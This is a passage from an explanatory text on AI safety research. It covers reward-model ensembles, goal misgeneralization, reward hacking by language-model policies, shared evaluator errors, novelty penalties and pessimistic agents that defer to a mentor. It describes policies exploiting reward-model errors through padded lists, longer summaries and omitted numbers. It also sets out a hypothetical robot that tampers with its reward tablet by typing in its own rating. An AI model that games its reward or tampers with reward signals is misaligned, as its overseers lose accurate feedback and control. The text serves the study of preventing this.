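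k and N determine how much the networks must agree before the agent stops asking. Suppose a share p of the networks predict 1 point for answering "8" to a picture of a boot, and the rest predict 0 points for any digit. Under the 1-of-20 rule, answering "8" scores a point only if all 20 sampled networks predict one, which has probability p²⁰. The expected score is therefore also p²⁰, which exceeds the 0.25 reward for asking only if p is above 93 per cent.

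| Rule | Share of networks that must expect a point for "8" before the agent says it |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 (the average) | 25% |
| 5 of 10 | 60% |
| 1 of 10 | 87% |
| 1 of 20 | 93% |

In the experiment, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help as follows.

| Pictures | Policy computed for each picture separately | One policy for all the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2% | Almost never |
| Letters | 68% | 6% |
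| Clothes | 89% | 29% |

The agent asks less often in the last column because the rule selects the networks that are least favourable on average over thousands of pictures. A network that predicts no points for one boot may predict a point for another, so these networks are not the least favourable for every picture. A designer who wants caution in a single critical situation therefore has to apply the rule to that situation alone.

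The agent can also find cautious actions that nobody has labelled as cautious. In a second task, naming digit a earned a + 1 points if it was right and lost (a + 2)/9 points if it was wrong. Guessing 9 could win 10 points or lose about 1.2, while guessing 0 could win 1 or lose about 0.2. If all ten digits are equally likely, every guess loses 0.1 points on average, so an agent that maximises its average score has no reason to prefer one. On pictures of clothes, the more robust policies chose lower digits, which put fewer points at risk.

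The last task was a small driving simulation. The car gained 1 point for each square it moved forward and lost points equal to twice its current speed when it hit an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When they appeared on the road, policies that averaged over the networks almost always drove at full speed, while more robust policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks penalised collisions on the road as well as in the ditches, and others did not. Driving in training could not have shown which networks were right, and their disagreement affected the car's behaviour only after the obstacles moved.

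The researchers also varied the amount of training data in the digit task, after adding a little noise to the rewards. With 1 per cent of the digits, even the robust policies were not cautious, because the networks had not learned that asking for help earns a small but steady reward. With 10 per cent, a more robust rule again led to more requests for help, and the effect was stronger than with all the digits. A Bayesian robot's doubt about lava stayed the same after a million lava-free maps, but an ensemble's doubt is not guaranteed to last, and more familiar data may make the ensemble less cautious about unfamiliar things.

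### When all the networks agree

An ensemble's disagreement reveals an alternative only if at least one member has learned it. Suppose one training run in a thousand produces a CoinRun agent that pursues the coin. An ensemble of 20 would have a 98 per cent chance of containing no such agent. An ensemble of 2,000 would probably contain one or two, but the 1-of-20 rule would seldom draw them. If the training method never produces such an agent, adding networks won't help. Langosco and colleagues found the same failure in training runs with different random starts, so an ordinary ensemble of their agents would probably agree on running to the end.

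Shared biases also affected the digit experiment. When the 1-of-20 policy did not ask for help with a letter, it was usually a letter that looks like a digit, such as o, s or z. The networks all classified an o as a 0, although nobody had specified a right answer for letters.

Even the agent's choice to ask depended on a bias shared by its networks. None of them had been trained on the reward for asking when the picture was a boot, but they all predicted 0.25. *Learning to Be Cautious* explains that training commonly favours small weights. Because the reward for asking was always the same, the weights linking its predicted value to the picture shrank towards zero, leaving a constant prediction. Asking therefore looked safe, because it was the only action for which the networks' predictions matched.

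This was useful because asking was meant to be safe. If no help had been available for pictures of clothes, and nothing in training had shown that help could be unavailable, the networks would still have agreed on 0.25. The researchers also trained agents on a version in which a signal showed whether help was available, and asking when the signal was off lost about 1.2 points. Those agents essentially never asked in that case. They had learned from experience when not to ask, and would not have known it from their uncertainty alone.

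### Recent work on goal misgeneralization

More recently, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examined how rare informative levels can be before training goes wrong. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the substitute goal can score badly on the true goal there. Suppose a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the substitute goal everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best possible average return, it can produce this agent whenever α ≤ ε. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, and inductive bias determines whether it does.

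The 2 per cent of distinguishing levels that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule, because the share needed varied across three grid worlds. In a maze with cheese that was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent before the mouse reliably learned to look for the cheese. It needed a similar share in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent when the cheese usually lay on a dish.

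The proposed remedy is to let an *adversary*, a second part of the training system, choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary finds levels where the cheese is away from the corner, and the mouse trains on them. In theory, if an agent's worst shortfall is within ε of the smallest achievable, its score will be within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels. The strongest adversary, which was given the best possible score for each level, prevented misgeneralization even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Adversaries that had to estimate that score were less reliable, and in the game with keys and chests one of them did worse than ordinary training.

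This method removes the ambiguity during training, so it doesn't make the agent any more cautious. It requires levels that distinguish the intended goal from the substitute, and a correct reward on those levels. If the original levels include none and the adversary can't create any, the agent learns the substitute goal as before. Abdel Sadek and colleagues still call goal misgeneralization a critical, open problem. It is also uncertain how often it happens outside the laboratory, because many of the known examples come from experiments designed to produce it. Shah and colleagues say this of their own examples.

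Brown and Young tried to predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and often trained them again with a different object. Then they let each agent choose between two objects in 276 combinations, most of which it had never met. The agents' choices were largely consistent, even though training had not specified them. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give every object a single score, and in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

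The scores depended on the whole history of training. Agents continued to value features from the first stage even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from the order of its training stages, so far only for small mazes. Two agents whose training ends with the same task may therefore do it equally well but choose different objects in a new maze.

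## Reward models for language models outside their training data

The CoinRun agent received its reward from the game. Nobody can write a reward like that for a chatbot, so developers usually ask people to choose between pairs of answers, fit a *reward model* to their choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. The reward model is a neural network, and its inductive bias determines how it scores answers unlike any that people compared. Training the chatbot then moves it towards answers of that unfamiliar kind.

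### What comparisons leave open

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. The question is the *prompt*, x. A rater sees two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. Developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, which also described the owner's choices between two recordings:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

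The predicted choice between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. If r gives the answers 3 points and 1 point, a reward that gives them 103 and 101 predicts the same choices. So does any reward of the form r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and C(x) is a constant that can differ between prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the fitted reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant. It recommends comparing answers of similar quality, because if one answer nearly always wins, it is hard to tell from the choices how much better it is.

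The constant is harmless when the chatbot only has to choose an answer. In *best-of-n* selection, it writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score, and a constant leaves their order unchanged. Developers can also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a policy π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies this quantity by the same factor for each answer, so the probabilities don't change. The rain that the owner enjoyed was similar, because it added the same reward to every plan she could make.

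Comparing scores between prompts is less safe. A developer who wants a person to review the chatbot's worst answers can't find them by looking for the lowest scores, because a low score may reflect only the constant.

### Taking a minimum over several models

The constant also causes trouble for a developer who trains several reward models to guard against the worst case. Suppose model 1 prefers answer A by 1 point and model 2 prefers answer B by 2 points. The data do not determine either model's constant, so all three rows below fit the data equally well.

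| Constants | Scores for A | Scores for B | Higher average | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 sits higher | 1 and 5 | 0 and 7 | B | A |
| Model 1 sits higher | 6 and 0 | 5 and 2 | B | B |
| Each model's two scores add up to zero | 0.5 and −1 | −0.5 and 1 | B | B |

The average makes the same kind of comparison in every row. In the first two rows, the minimum follows the model with the lower constant. A median over three models can fail in the same way, and so can a variance penalty, because differing constants add variance unrelated to the answers.

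*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero, as in the last row. Like the reference points in Lavaland, this zero is a convention that no comparison can confirm. Reward models trained on ratings of single answers, such as whether a source text supports a summary, do not have this problem.

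### How a policy leaves the data behind

A chatbot in training creates its own distribution shift, whereas the kitchen robot's came from a drawing that the owner's daughter left on the table. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points and β is 0.5, the optimal policy makes that answer e⁴ (about 55) times as likely, relative to the others, as it would with the correct score. Researchers call exploiting such errors to earn high scores *reward hacking*.

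Best-of-n has the same effect without any further training. The divergence between the selected answers and the original model's answers is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.2 for two answers, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a very good one, but also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

The penalty in RLHF limits how far the policy can move from the reference model but does not correct the reward model's errors. Developers also want the policy to move away from the reference model wherever that would improve its answers.

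### Models that agree until selection begins

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether several reward models would disagree about overrated answers. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fitted each model to the same human judgements five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

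On new data from the same source, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest predicted raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For helpful dialogue replies, the figures were 69.2 per cent and 0.6 points.

When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these cases must have been near-ties, but the answers one model picked also scored markedly lower with models from other pretraining runs. Models from the same run shared part of that model's overestimate. RLHF reduced agreement further, especially when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak.

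An ensemble can use this disagreement. The researchers selected summaries using either one reward model or the average of five, then used a larger reward model to compare them with the original policy's summaries.

| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from separate pretraining runs | 90% |

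The choice of rule made little difference. The plain average usually did about as well as any other, and the minimum did worse overall. RLHF moved the policy much further from the original than selection did, and sometimes the larger model's score fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most often with single models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. The larger model had learned from these human judgements. A second judge, a language model that had not learned from them, found more reward hacking.

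The researchers also examined five habits that the policies acquired under RLHF and that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8 per cent of the answers that people had compared, but about 50 per cent of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages copied into them became about twice as long. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

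Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles of reward models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Simplicity bias could contribute, since length and format are easier to recognise than usefulness.

### One formula for the average, the worst case and the variance penalty

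Developers have combined reward models by averaging them, taking the minimum, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one score:

r̃ = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)]

E averages over the models. The score r̃ is the lowest value an imagined adversary can reach by giving more weight to the least favourable models, when each unit of divergence from equal weights adds β to the score. r̃ approaches the models' average score as β grows and their minimum score as β approaches zero. If the models' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then r̃ is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

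The last formula gives developers a default for the variance penalty, which they would otherwise have to tune. It uses the same β as the RLHF objective, though Hahami and colleagues note that the two values could differ.

They also derive a Bayesian version, in which the sign of the uncertainty term is reversed. It treats e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages this over the models. The score is β · log E[e^(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution, so greater uncertainty raises an answer's score. A policy using this score would be less cautious than one using the average reward.

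Suppose eight of ten reward models give an elaborate answer 2 points and the other two give it −2, while all ten give a plain answer 0. The elaborate answer has an average score of 1.2 and a minimum of −2. Its other scores depend on β.

| β | Adversarial score | Variance approximation | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 | 1.94 |

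With a β of 1 or less, the adversarial score is higher for the plain answer. At 0.25, the variance approximation puts the elaborate answer far below −2, although no model scored it below −2. The approximation also depends on the variance, which a small ensemble estimates badly. With five models, the typical error is about 71 per cent.

If all ten models gave the elaborate answer 2 points, every column would contain 2 for every β. Whichever of these rules the developer chose, the policy would not be cautious.

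### Pessimism from separate parts of the data

Many developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy's probabilities then imply a reward, β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), again up to a constant for each prompt. DPO can also overoptimise, with the policy's answers improving for a while and then getting worse as training continues.

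*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which splits the comparisons into several parts and trains one policy on each. To align the constants in the policies' implied rewards, PEPO subtracts from each reward its average over the answers to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. It then takes the minimum of the adjusted rewards, so an answer is likely only if every policy supports it.

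They prove that the shortfall of this method relative to any other policy π* depends on how well the data cover the answers that π* would give. Their measure of coverage for one prompt is

C* = Σ π*(y | x)² / π_data(y | x)

where the sum runs over answers and π_data is the probability that an answer appears in the data. If π* always gives an answer that makes up a quarter of the data, C* is 4. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst C* of any policy. If some answer appears once in a million cases, that value is at least a million, even if no sensible policy would ever give the answer.

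The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and the data it requires grows exponentially with the range of the reward. Barla and colleagues also tested PEPO on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. After PEPO training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave better answers than the original model in 76.1 per cent of comparisons, and Mistral-7B did so in 87.2 per cent. The better of two rival methods reached 70.7 and 82.8 per cent. Two or three policies were enough to stop the decline seen with DPO. Adding more made the results worse for two of the models, because each policy had less data to learn from.

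One version of PEPO draws an answer from a single policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the other policies are to give it. Leaving the constants aside, suppose that one policy gives answer A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.95. On average, one draw in ten will be accepted. If the two policies gave identical probabilities, every draw would be accepted. Barla and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could reply "I do not know" after too many rejected draws, but they leave this for later work.

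That would be caution in the sense used so far, because disagreement triggers it. But the policies all start from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found less diversity in ensembles of that kind. They object that pessimistic methods like this one account only for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of comparisons. With more data, the policies would agree about the answers that people had compared, but could still share a bias about all the others.

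### Conservative training before a second stage

Developers sometimes train a policy on recorded comparisons, then let it generate new answers and learn from a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that stayed close to its reference in the first stage has more opportunity to exploit the reward model in the second, rather than less, as one would expect.

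The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. In a second stage, they trained each version on grade-school maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured the damage by how far the reward score rose above the share of correct answers, both relative to their starting values, and added this up over the second stage.

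| β in the first stage | Damage in the second stage | Spread of the three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

They explain this by saying that conservative training narrows the range of the policy's answers and pushes them into areas where the reward model is unreliable. Their measurements do not support much of this explanation. The policies' randomness was nearly the same at all three values of β, and the most conservative policy's answers lay closer to the reward model's training data. They also derive in their appendix that randomness increases with β, but the explanation holds only if it decreases.

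The damage figures are doubtful too. The damage measure counts only positive values of the gap, but the gap was negative for most of the second stage and reached about −3 million for the least conservative policy. The second-stage penalty for moving away from the starting policy also grew with β, so the three runs differed in more than their first stage. The experiment covered only one model family and three values of β, so it gives a reason to test the assumption that conservative training is safe but doesn't refute that assumption.

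Disagreement within an ensemble can rise without making the policy more cautious. The three reward models disagreed more about the policy with the most damage, but that policy was trained on their average, and its objective did not penalise disagreement.

### Errors that all the models share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what disagreement can reveal. In the simplest case, with aligned constants, model j gives an answer the score

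sⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the models share, and uⱼ is the error of model j alone. If there are J models and these errors are independent of each other, the error of their average has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Their expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J, which does not contain c at all.

No number of scores can reveal the shared error, because adding any quantity h to q and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged. An excellent answer that all the models judge correctly can therefore receive the same scores as a poor one that they all overrate by the same amount. Scores cannot separate quality from shared error, just as a person's behaviour could not separate her reward from her way of planning. Telling them apart requires someone to check the answers by means other than these models' scores.

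If the errors of any two models in an ensemble of J models have correlation ρ, the ensemble is worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. When ρ is one half, adding models soon stops helping, because an ensemble of any size is worth less than two independent models. Afrin and Shihab tested four reward models from three families and found that they were worth about 1.5, which implies a ρ of slightly more than one half. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading language models from seven families were worth about two independent judges.

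| Models | Independent models they are worth | Share of the average's error variance that is common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 2,000 | 2.0 | Almost 100% |

On these figures, about half of an individual model's error would show up as disagreement between models, but much less of the error that a policy exploits would. Averaging four models removes most of their separate errors, so 80 per cent of the error that a policy can exploit by searching for a high average is shared. If the errors are normally distributed, the models disagree no more about the answer with the highest average than about any other, however much they overrate it.

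This also explains why Eisenstein and colleagues saw so much disagreement. They often optimised against one reward model and used the others only as a check, which exposes errors that the others don't share. Optimising the policy against all the models together removes that check.

These estimates are rough. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against an outside reward model, and they prove that random error in that model is indistinguishable from error shared by the whole ensemble, so the true correlation may be lower. Eisenstein and colleagues chose their five habits by hand, so shared failures on all five do not establish a general failure rate.

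Afrin and Shihab also tried every combination of five reward models on maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and about 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer. Averaging all five reward models selected a correct answer for 10 per cent. Taking the minimum, penalising variance and using more elaborate rules did not do reliably better. Compared with single models, the full ensemble raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It reduced overrating more clearly. Only 3 per cent of the small model's answers were correct, so results might differ for stronger models.

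The remaining error matters more when the search covers more candidates. If errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the constants are zero, the answer selected from K candidates is overrated on average by at most √(2v · log K). This limit triples when K rises from 2 to 512, while replacing one model with four that are equivalent to 1.5 independent models lowers it by only about 18 per cent.

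Continued training can have the same result as a longer search. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve grade-school maths problems using a reward from four evaluators: itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability they assigned to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. Accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so even evaluators from four families shared errors that the policy could exploit.

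Shared errors are easy to expose on maths problems, because anyone can check the answers, but harder to expose on other questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer who used one of these models to look for shared errors on open-ended prompts could reach the opposite conclusion with the other.

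### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can also lower the score of unfamiliar answers whether or not any models disagree about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n selection. They take one inner layer of a reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict that layer's output for typical answers. The second network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for others, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. The adjusted score is

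r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the layer's actual output, P is the prediction, and λ is a weight that the developer chooses.

Yu and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question. They trained the predictor only on answers to grade-school maths problems, then used it on those problems, harder maths and a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows how often the method chose a correct answer from 512.

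| Selection by | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | Other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Novelty penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on grade-school maths peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell as the number of answers increased. The penalty prevented most of that fall. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in an unusual format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

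On the other two sets of tasks, the best method ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical answer. This makes the penalty look like a good safeguard when the reward model is unreliable, but it also shows that the penalty favors familiar answers, whether or not they are correct. An answer better than anything in the training data loses points for being unusual, as the pot of gold did for Alice's robot.

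A better predictor can weaken the safeguard. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network that predicted the layer with about half the error, final accuracy fell from 82.2 to 80.2 per cent. They think the larger network had also become good at predicting the layer for unfamiliar answers, so it no longer distinguished them from familiar ones. How well the penalty works depends on how the predictor generalises, which its training data do not determine.

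The penalty cannot be expected to catch errors in answers that resemble the training data. Lists made up about 8 per cent of the answers in the dialogue data that Eisenstein and colleagues used. A predictor trained on those answers would probably handle lists well, so a chatbot could turn every reply into a list without losing much of its score.

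## Agents that hand control to a mentor when in doubt

The novelty penalty for chatbot answers depends on how a second neural network generalises. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) asked whether an agent's own beliefs could keep it away from the unfamiliar, and what they could prove about such an agent if it had unlimited computing time. Their agent has a *mentor*, a person or a policy that the designers trust, who can act in its place.

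A mentor may permit the robot to do something she would not do if she acted in its place. The tired owner would have let the robot clear the jars she treasured, but she would not have thrown them out herself. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise that a plan leads to disaster, even if she would never cause that disaster by accident on her own.

An agent that must find the best policy by itself eventually has to try actions it cannot undo. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a state a *trap* if entering it makes an agent lose reward in proportion to the time that follows. The paper bounds the losses of an agent that can let an advisor act for it, provided that the environment is one of finitely many finite-state Markov decision processes. Cohen and Hutter drop that restriction and let the environment depend on its entire history.

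### How the pessimistic agent decides

The agent spreads its probability over *world-models*. Each of these gives the chance of every possible next observation and reward, given the whole history and the next action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent sees the reward it gets at each step. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, ranks the world-models from most to least probable, and keeps the top ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the posterior. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

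min V(π, ν) over the world-models ν that it has kept

where V is the discounted total reward that π can expect under ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The agent also has probabilities for how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X of the mentor's behaviour in that world. Let Y be the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy and Z a random positive number, for example one between 0 and 2. The mentor takes over if X > Y + Z or if Y is 0.

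Suppose the kitchen robot has always washed the owner's iron pans by hand, never in the dishwasher. Three world-models fit what it has observed every evening so far.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of washing by hand | Value of using the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Wear | 17% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Ruin | 3% | 0.7 | 0 |

An expected-reward agent uses the dishwasher, which is worth 0.856 on average. What the pessimistic agent does depends on β.

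| β | World-models kept | Worst value of the dishwasher | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Harmless | 0.9 | Dishwasher |
| 0.95 | Harmless, wear | 0.8 | Dishwasher |
| 0.99 | Harmless, wear, ruin | 0 | By hand |

Washing by hand cannot change the three probabilities, because the world-models differ only about the dishwasher. The ruin model therefore keeps its probability of 3 per cent and affects the robot's choice at any β of 0.97 or more.

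With β at 0.99, Y is 0.7. If the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to use the dishwasher or wash by hand, it hands over to her on about one evening in 23. If she uses the dishwasher and the pans come out well, the robot rules out the ruin model and uses the dishwasher from then on. If she washes them by hand, the robot concludes that this is what she does and expects her to do no better than it would, so it stops handing over and still won't use the dishwasher.

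### Performance and questions in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and the chance that the agent defers goes to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the actual rewards always stay above some small positive number. They give no rate for either result, so an agent could need the mentor's help for a very long time.

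The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. It is wary of actions whose results it cannot predict, but it has seen the results of both choices many times.

### Events without a precedent

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the destruction of the owner's pans. The argument uses a copy of the true environment in which reward drops to zero forever once E occurs. Until E occurs, the copy and the true environment predict the same data, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the copy among its world-models, every plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then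 chooses another plan or, if all its plans have a worst-case value of zero, hands control to the mentor.

Let w be the prior probability of the true environment and c·w that of the copy. The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

The designer does not have to define E, or even think of it. The set of world-models only has to be rich enough to include the copy, which requires an upper limit on the computation needed to detect E. So this guarantee depends on both an ambiguity that data cannot resolve and a decision rule that takes the ambiguity into account.

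The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 1 per cent and c is one in a thousand, β has to be 0.9999999 to limit the chance of failure to 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start, so that the agent begins with a higher probability for the true environment. If that raised w to one half, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

The theorem covers events that an action completes immediately. In a forum post with the same title, Cohen explains that "taking an action that will probably cause E later" is also an event, so the theorem can cover delayed harm. But recognising such an event may take much more computation, in which case the agent's world-models may not include the copy that would protect against it.

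### Two explanations of the same rewards

World-models can also differ in where reward comes from. Suppose the owner types a rating into a tablet every evening, and that number is the robot's reward. In one world-model the reward is how satisfied she is, and in the other it is whatever number somebody enters. Both fit all the ratings so far.

Suppose tidying earns 0.7 an evening under both world-models. If the robot types in its own rating, it gets 1 under the tablet model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model. With even odds and a discount rate of 0.9, trying this once and then doing whatever pays better is worth a discounted average of 0.82 an evening, so an expected-reward agent has reason to tamper with the tablet. The expected information gain that gave the robot a reason to defer in the off-switch game gives it a reason to experiment here. A pessimistic agent that keeps both world-models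 values the experiment at 0.64, its value under the satisfaction model, so it keeps tidying.

Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and don't claim to have settled the matter. Cohen expects the argument to require a much lower β than the theorem would need to rule out a complicated catastrophe.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar behaviour from an agent that maximises expected reward. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. An agent that has learned to expect rewards near 1 has little to gain from an untried plan and could lose a great deal.

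If the ruin model in the pan example predicts −L instead of 0, the dishwasher has an average value of 0.856 − 0.03L. An expected-reward agent then washes by hand once L is above 5.2, without needing a worst-case rule or β.

A mentor takes control in two circumstances. Under the *safety trigger*, a mentor acts for one step whenever the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. With L at 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance that every future reward will be −L is enough to activate the trigger. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor stays in control for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. At a discount rate of 0.9, these random periods would take up more than half of the agent's time around step 1,000, about 19 per cent around step one million and 3 per cent around step one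 billion.

The *regret* theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, leaving out any whose chance of selection is negligible. Over the first T steps, the number of steps from which the agent would go on to do noticeably worse than that mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so these steps make up a shrinking share of the total. The theorem assumes that the prior gives the true environment some weight and that real rewards are never negative.

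Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety trigger applies is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is again the prior weight of the true environment. For an L of 1,000, a γ of 0.9 and a w of 1 per cent, that is about 46,000 steps over the agent's lifetime. The proof relies on the agent's confidence about the near future rather than its confidence that *no* future reward will ever be negative, which could grow more slowly than any computable function.

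Their safety theorem measures the complexity of an event E by K(E), the length in bits of the shortest program that checks whether E has just happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a constant C that is the same for all events, the optimising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has. The reason is close to the one in the earlier paper. AIXI's prior includes programs that reproduce the history so far and then give −L forever from the moment E occurs, and the simpler E is, the more weight they have. This guarantee is certain, whereas Cohen and Hutter's holds with high probability, and it does not get weaker if the true environment is complicated.

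However, there is a tradeoff between the two theorems' guarantees. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the agent needs, and the regret bound grows with the square of L or faster. At an L of 1,000, which covers only events with K(E) + C below ten bits, one term of the bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is so large that the bound is uninformative for about the first 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent might do far better than the bound guarantees.

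### Caution from a rule and caution from a prior

Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious because it plans for the worst of the world-models it keeps, so its prior could be an ordinary one as long as it contained the pessimistic copies. If the agent averaged over its world-models instead, it would use the dishwasher. Inverse Reward Design also planned for the worst case, but over sampled reward weights.

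The Golden Handcuffs agent does average reward over possible environments. It avoids untried plans for the same reason that an expected-reward robot stayed out of the locked study, because the designer's prior made the average reward for entering negative. The agent's prior over environments has this effect for every simple event at once, without the designer listing them.

Time alone does not reduce either agent's caution about a given event. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the odds between the true environment and its copy stay fixed, and Ebtekar and Cohen's condition on L does not depend on how many steps have passed. The caution ends once there is a precedent. After the owner has used the dishwasher without harm, the pessimistic agent can discard the world-model that predicted ruin. With the Golden Handcuffs, a very large L extends the caution beyond the first occurrence. If L is 100 times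 2^(K(E) + C), mentors have to bring about E nine times before the optimising part can do so.

In both designs, the agent comes to ask the mentor only rarely, but its avoidance persists. The optimising part of the Golden Handcuffs agent has no incentive to ask, because it plans as if no mentor would ever take over. The designers program the handover separately.

### When nobody supplies the reward

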